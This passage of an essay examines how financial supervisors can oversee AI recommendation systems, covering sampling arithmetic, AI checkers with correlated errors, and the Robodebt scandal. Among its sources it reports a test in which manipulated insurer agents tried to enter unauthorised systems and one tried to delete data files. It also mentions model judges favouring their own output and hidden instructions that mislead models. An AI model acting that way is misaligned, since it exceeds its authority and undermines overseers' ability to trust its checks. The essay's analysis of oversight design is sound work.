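The fourth premise depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose the authority fully checks its 40 most severe recommendations each week and has 60 hours of reviewer time left for the other 360, of which 5%, or 18, are wrong. Reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of the 360. If such a short check catches 20% of errors, they would stop 3.6 a week on average. Alternatively, they could pick 80 at random and spend 45 minutes on each. That sample would contain four wrong recommendations on average, and if a full check catches 80% of errors, they would stop 3.2.

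The two methods do about equally well here. In general, approving every case stops more errors on the spot if the short check's detection rate is more than 22% (10 ÷ 45) of the full check's. That seems quite likely when most errors are obvious, so the case for sampling has to depend on what the authority learns from it.

A team that fully checks 80 cases a week will have checked 800 after ten weeks, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, excluding errors that even a full check misses. Short approvals give no such estimate, because nobody knows what they missed. Staff with 45 minutes per case can also investigate why a recommendation was wrong, while a reviewer with ten minutes is more likely to correct the case and move on. If six of the 18 weekly errors come from one outdated set of internal limits, replacing it prevents about 300 errors a year.

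A sample with no errors can still leave many errors undetected in the full set of cases. If 300 random cases contain no error of a certain kind, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). At 360 recommendations a week, a 1% rate would mean about 187 errors a year. Any particular bank's case also has a 78% chance of being left out of the week's sample.

Sampling must also include firms for which the system made no recommendation. The team that inspects 40 of its 1,000 firms, all chosen by an AI ranking, could give five of those visits to firms picked at random from the rest. If 5% of the firms left off the list have a serious problem, five visits have a 23% chance of finding at least one, and 20 visits over four years have a 64% chance. This is slow, but without random visits the team would learn about such firms only when something went wrong.

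Testing has to cover the whole process. On the panel that GFTN summarised, Ian Phoenix of the FCA cited a figure from the research firm Gartner that three AI agents in a chain, each 80% accurate, are all right only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%, if their mistakes are independent and none corrects another). An authority that tested its search, summary and assessment tools separately could pass all three and still get a poor recommendation.

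Monitoring outcomes means tracking how often a bank's reply overturns a finding, how many orders the authority lifts early, and which firms needed attention soon after the system had recommended none. A sudden rise in such cases after a software update is a good reason to investigate. A low number of objections is harder to interpret, because a small firm may find it cheaper to comply with a mistaken finding than to contest it.

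### Why a person should still decide some cases

A bank can't switch supervisors the way it can switch software suppliers. If its supervisor orders it to suspend its dividend, the bank has to obey, and it is entitled to ask why. Saying that the system is right 97% of the time would not explain the order, because the supervisor could say the same to the 3% of banks that the system gets wrong.

Philosophers of law have a standard example of this problem, from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The probability that any one spectator got in without paying is 50.1%, which would be enough to win a civil case if probability were all that mattered. Yet most people think it would be wrong to make a randomly chosen spectator pay, since none of the evidence concerns that person specifically. System-level oversight has the same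 limitation, because it can show that orders are usually justified, but justifying an order against Bank A requires evidence about that bank.

Firms also differ in ways that no test set covers. For example, contracts lock in four of Bank A's largest depositors. Administrative law has long required authorities to allow for such differences. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a UK ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and a company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords held that the ministry could have such a rule as long as it stayed willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The company lost, but a system that applied the £25 rule with nobody able to make an exception would not have met that condition. Likewise, the right to be heard would mean little if nobody who read the bank's reply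 could change the result.

Someone has to answer for a decision in court or before a parliament, and that is hard to do if they have never seen the case.

The arguments for reviewing each case are convincing for binding orders, fines and decisions about named people, but much less so for a reminder about a late return. They support only meaningful review, so an authority can't use them to defend a one-minute approval. For a severe measure, its only honest choices are to make time for a proper review or not to use the system for that measure.

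### What officials said in 2026

Several official bodies moved towards overseeing systems in 2026, but they were writing about AI in the firms they regulate. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, discusses the practical problem in the most detail. An AI agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them. The report argues that as firms use more agents, people can't realistically monitor them in real time, and another AI may sometimes have to help. It also lists the assumption "that human involvement ensures effective oversight" as a misconception.

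The Financial Stability Board did include individual approval among its options for oversight. A human could approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim, or approve an agent's high-risk actions at checkpoints. A dividend suspension would fit either description. The Board also suggested that firms investigate reviewers who approve everything unchanged, and define in advance what would trigger a switch between forms of oversight. Human oversight remained one of 12 voluntary practices in the final version of 15 October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In one of its case studies, a life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

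The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of market regulators, published a toolkit in May for supervising firms' AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) explains that the tools are non-binding and cover the whole life of AI systems, which range from simple machine learning to agents. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the toolkit also mentions some member authorities' experiments with AI that assesses other AI systems, or "AI as a judge". This is the closest that any of these documents comes to discussing supervisors' own tools, since an authority runs the judge, although the system being assessed may well belong to a firm.

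Also in May, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). On the panel that GFTN summarised, Phoenix and Kenneth Gay of the Monetary Authority of Singapore similarly said that a firm's board and senior management are accountable for the result, however much the firm leaves to an agent.

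The technical argument applies fully to supervisors, because an agent that takes hundreds of steps is just as hard to follow when a public authority owns it. The argument about accountability applies less well. A firm chooses how much risk to take partly with its own money, can compensate a customer, and has a supervisor that can fine its managers. An authority that makes a mistake puts other people's rights at risk. In the UK, the FCA is also generally immune from claims for damages unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights. The FCA and the Bank of England have voluntarily published the responsibilities of their own senior staff, modelled on the regime for firms, but no outside regulator can fine those staff under that regime. Accountability at supervisors would have to be at least as strong as at firms to replace approval of each case, and at present it is probably weaker.

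### AI systems that check other AI systems

An AI checker is a second system that examines the first system's recommendations. It can read every case, including those human reviewers don't have time for, and it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the automated check did far better than the human testers.

How much a second system adds by checking the first depends on the kind of error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. In 20 of them the first system slipped, for example by taking a figure from the wrong column, and the checker catches 90% of these. The other 30 come from a weakness both systems share, such as an outdated document in the same collection, and the checker catches only 10%. In total it catches 18 + 3 = 21 errors, or 42%. A supplier that tested the checker only on slips would truthfully report 90%. A third system with the same weaknesses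 would find very few of the 27 shared errors that remain.

The checker is still useful. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 950 correct recommendations, reviewers receive about 69 flagged cases, of which three in ten are wrong. Checking them at 45 minutes each takes 51 hours, compared with 750 hours for all 1,000. But staff may treat the unflagged cases as cleared, even though 29 of them are wrong.

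Models may also be biased judges. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on research tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. The size of this effect in supervision is unknown, because the study only covered research tasks. But a checker built on the same model as the first system could favour a recommendation because it would have written something similar. The problem would be worse if an authority used an AI judge to score its reviewers. A supervisor who correctly rewrote the order to Bank A might get a lower score than one who left it unchanged.

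Using another developer's model as the checker helps somewhat, although the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini were still clearly correlated in the study by Shi, Christ and colleagues. Giving the checker different evidence probably helps more. The Financial Stability Board considers comparing one model's output with another's most useful when the other model uses different data or methods. For Bank A, the checker should start from the raw records without seeing the first system's rationale, as a second human reviewer should. It should also avoid the bank's prose where possible, because a hidden instruction that misleads one model may also mislead the other.

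If the authority doesn't have the May annex, both systems will still report that the board never discussed its depositors. Their matching results will look like confirmation, so someone has to ask the bank whether any documents are missing.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest person often takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

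One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Much of the early blame still fell on them. A reviewer whose screen shows "board minutes reviewed" when the system has failed to open an annex is in a similar position, and the approval carries the reviewer's name.

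One option is to make a named senior official accountable for the system. This would place responsibility closer to the people who can change it, since a director, unlike a reviewer, can reduce the number of cases per reviewer or switch off the tool. The Financial Stability Board says that when machines do most of the monitoring, "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability", but this wording doesn't specify which individuals. An authority that adopted it could still decide, after something goes wrong, that the accountable individual was the reviewer.

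A senior official can also become a crumple zone. If the head of supervision can't stop a system that the technology department owns, or never sees its error rate, naming them as responsible only moves the blame to someone more senior. The official therefore needs the power to stop the system, money to fix it, and regular figures on errors, detection rates and minutes per case. They should have to sign those figures before the authority renews the system each year, so that it is hard for them to claim later that they didn't know.

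Someone who is accountable only for the system also can't answer Bank A's question about its own order. The bank needs an answer from someone who has considered its case. A reviewer who lacked the time or evidence to consider a case should be able to record this without penalty.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple formula rather than AI, but it is a good test of both kinds of oversight because the formula itself was the problem. From 2015, the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Where it had no better information, it assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

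Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The formula spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 each. She appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and receives a demand to repay money she was entitled to.

A reviewer who checked this case against the file would find that the tax record was genuine and the division correct. In the first year, staff did much of the work by hand but applied the same averaging, so human involvement did not prevent the error. A reviewer with her payslips could have cancelled her debt, but the next letter would still have used the same formula. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

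An independent reviewer did find the flaw by examining individual cases. In several decisions in 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and decisions at that level weren't published. The department didn't concede the point in court until November 2019.

System-level evidence was also available. In early 2017 officials acknowledged that about one in five people who received a first letter owed nothing. Comparing 100 random cases with payslips would have shown why. But monitoring only the amounts recovered would have made the scheme look like a success, because many people paid debts they didn't owe.

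Robodebt is also a warning about Green's alternative, because ministers had approved the scheme. Catherine Holmes's royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, and that the proposal put to cabinet left out both the averaging and the need for new legislation. Advance approval is a weak check when the proposal omits what the approvers need to know. Accountability was slow. In 2024, about seven years after Carney's first ruling, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times.

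A bank has lawyers and would have gone to court much sooner than most welfare recipients could, but a small payment firm might not have. If a supervisor's system rated a firm as badly run whenever its ten largest customers held over 25% of its funds, reviewers could correctly confirm the percentage in case after case even if the rule was wrong.

### Designs that combine both

People can combine the two by approving rules instead of cases. The Asian Banker describes a large bank where an AI agent proposes rules for detecting fraud across more than 80 million signals a day. The bank's analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect, and fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year, partly because of the system. The Asian Banker calls this the most hands-on form of oversight, but nobody approves the individual alerts that a rule produces. For a supervisor, approving a rule for late-return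 reminders would take an hour and replace thousands of individual approvals. Since a bad rule does harm in every case it applies to, as in Australia, that review has to include a check of the rule's legal basis and a trial on old cases with known results.

A fuller design would assign each part a different kind of error, and require evidence that it works.

| Part | Errors it is meant to stop | What it would have to show |
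|---|---|---|
| Approval of each rule | A flaw in the method or its legal basis | Results on past cases, checked against evidence the system did not use; a written legal opinion |
| Approval of each severe measure | Facts peculiar to one firm | A detection rate for omissions as well as wrong figures, with the real workload |
| AI checker | Slips in any case | A detection rate for errors that come from shared sources, reported separately |
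| Random sample, including firms with no recommendation | Causes that affect many cases | An error rate with its margin, and a list of causes found and fixed |
| Monitoring of outcomes and objections | Harm that appears only later | How quickly an upheld objection leads to a search for similar cases |
| Named senior official | Known problems that nobody fixes | Occasions on which the official limited or stopped the system |

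An authority that wants to drop individual approval for lighter measures can test the change first. For three months, reviewers would keep reviewing every case, while a separate team fully checked a random sample of the recommendations without seeing the reviewers' decisions. Comparing the two sets of results would show what share of errors the reviewers' short approvals stop. If the share is close to zero, the authority loses little by ending these approvals. If it is 30% or 40%, the authority should keep them until it has removed the causes of most errors.

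Oversight also needs a way for decisions in single cases to affect the whole system, which Australia lacked. The authority could decide in advance to suspend a rule once three objections to its results have been upheld for the same cause, and to let only the named official restart it, with written reasons. Under this policy, Carney's decisions would have stopped Robodebt in 2017.
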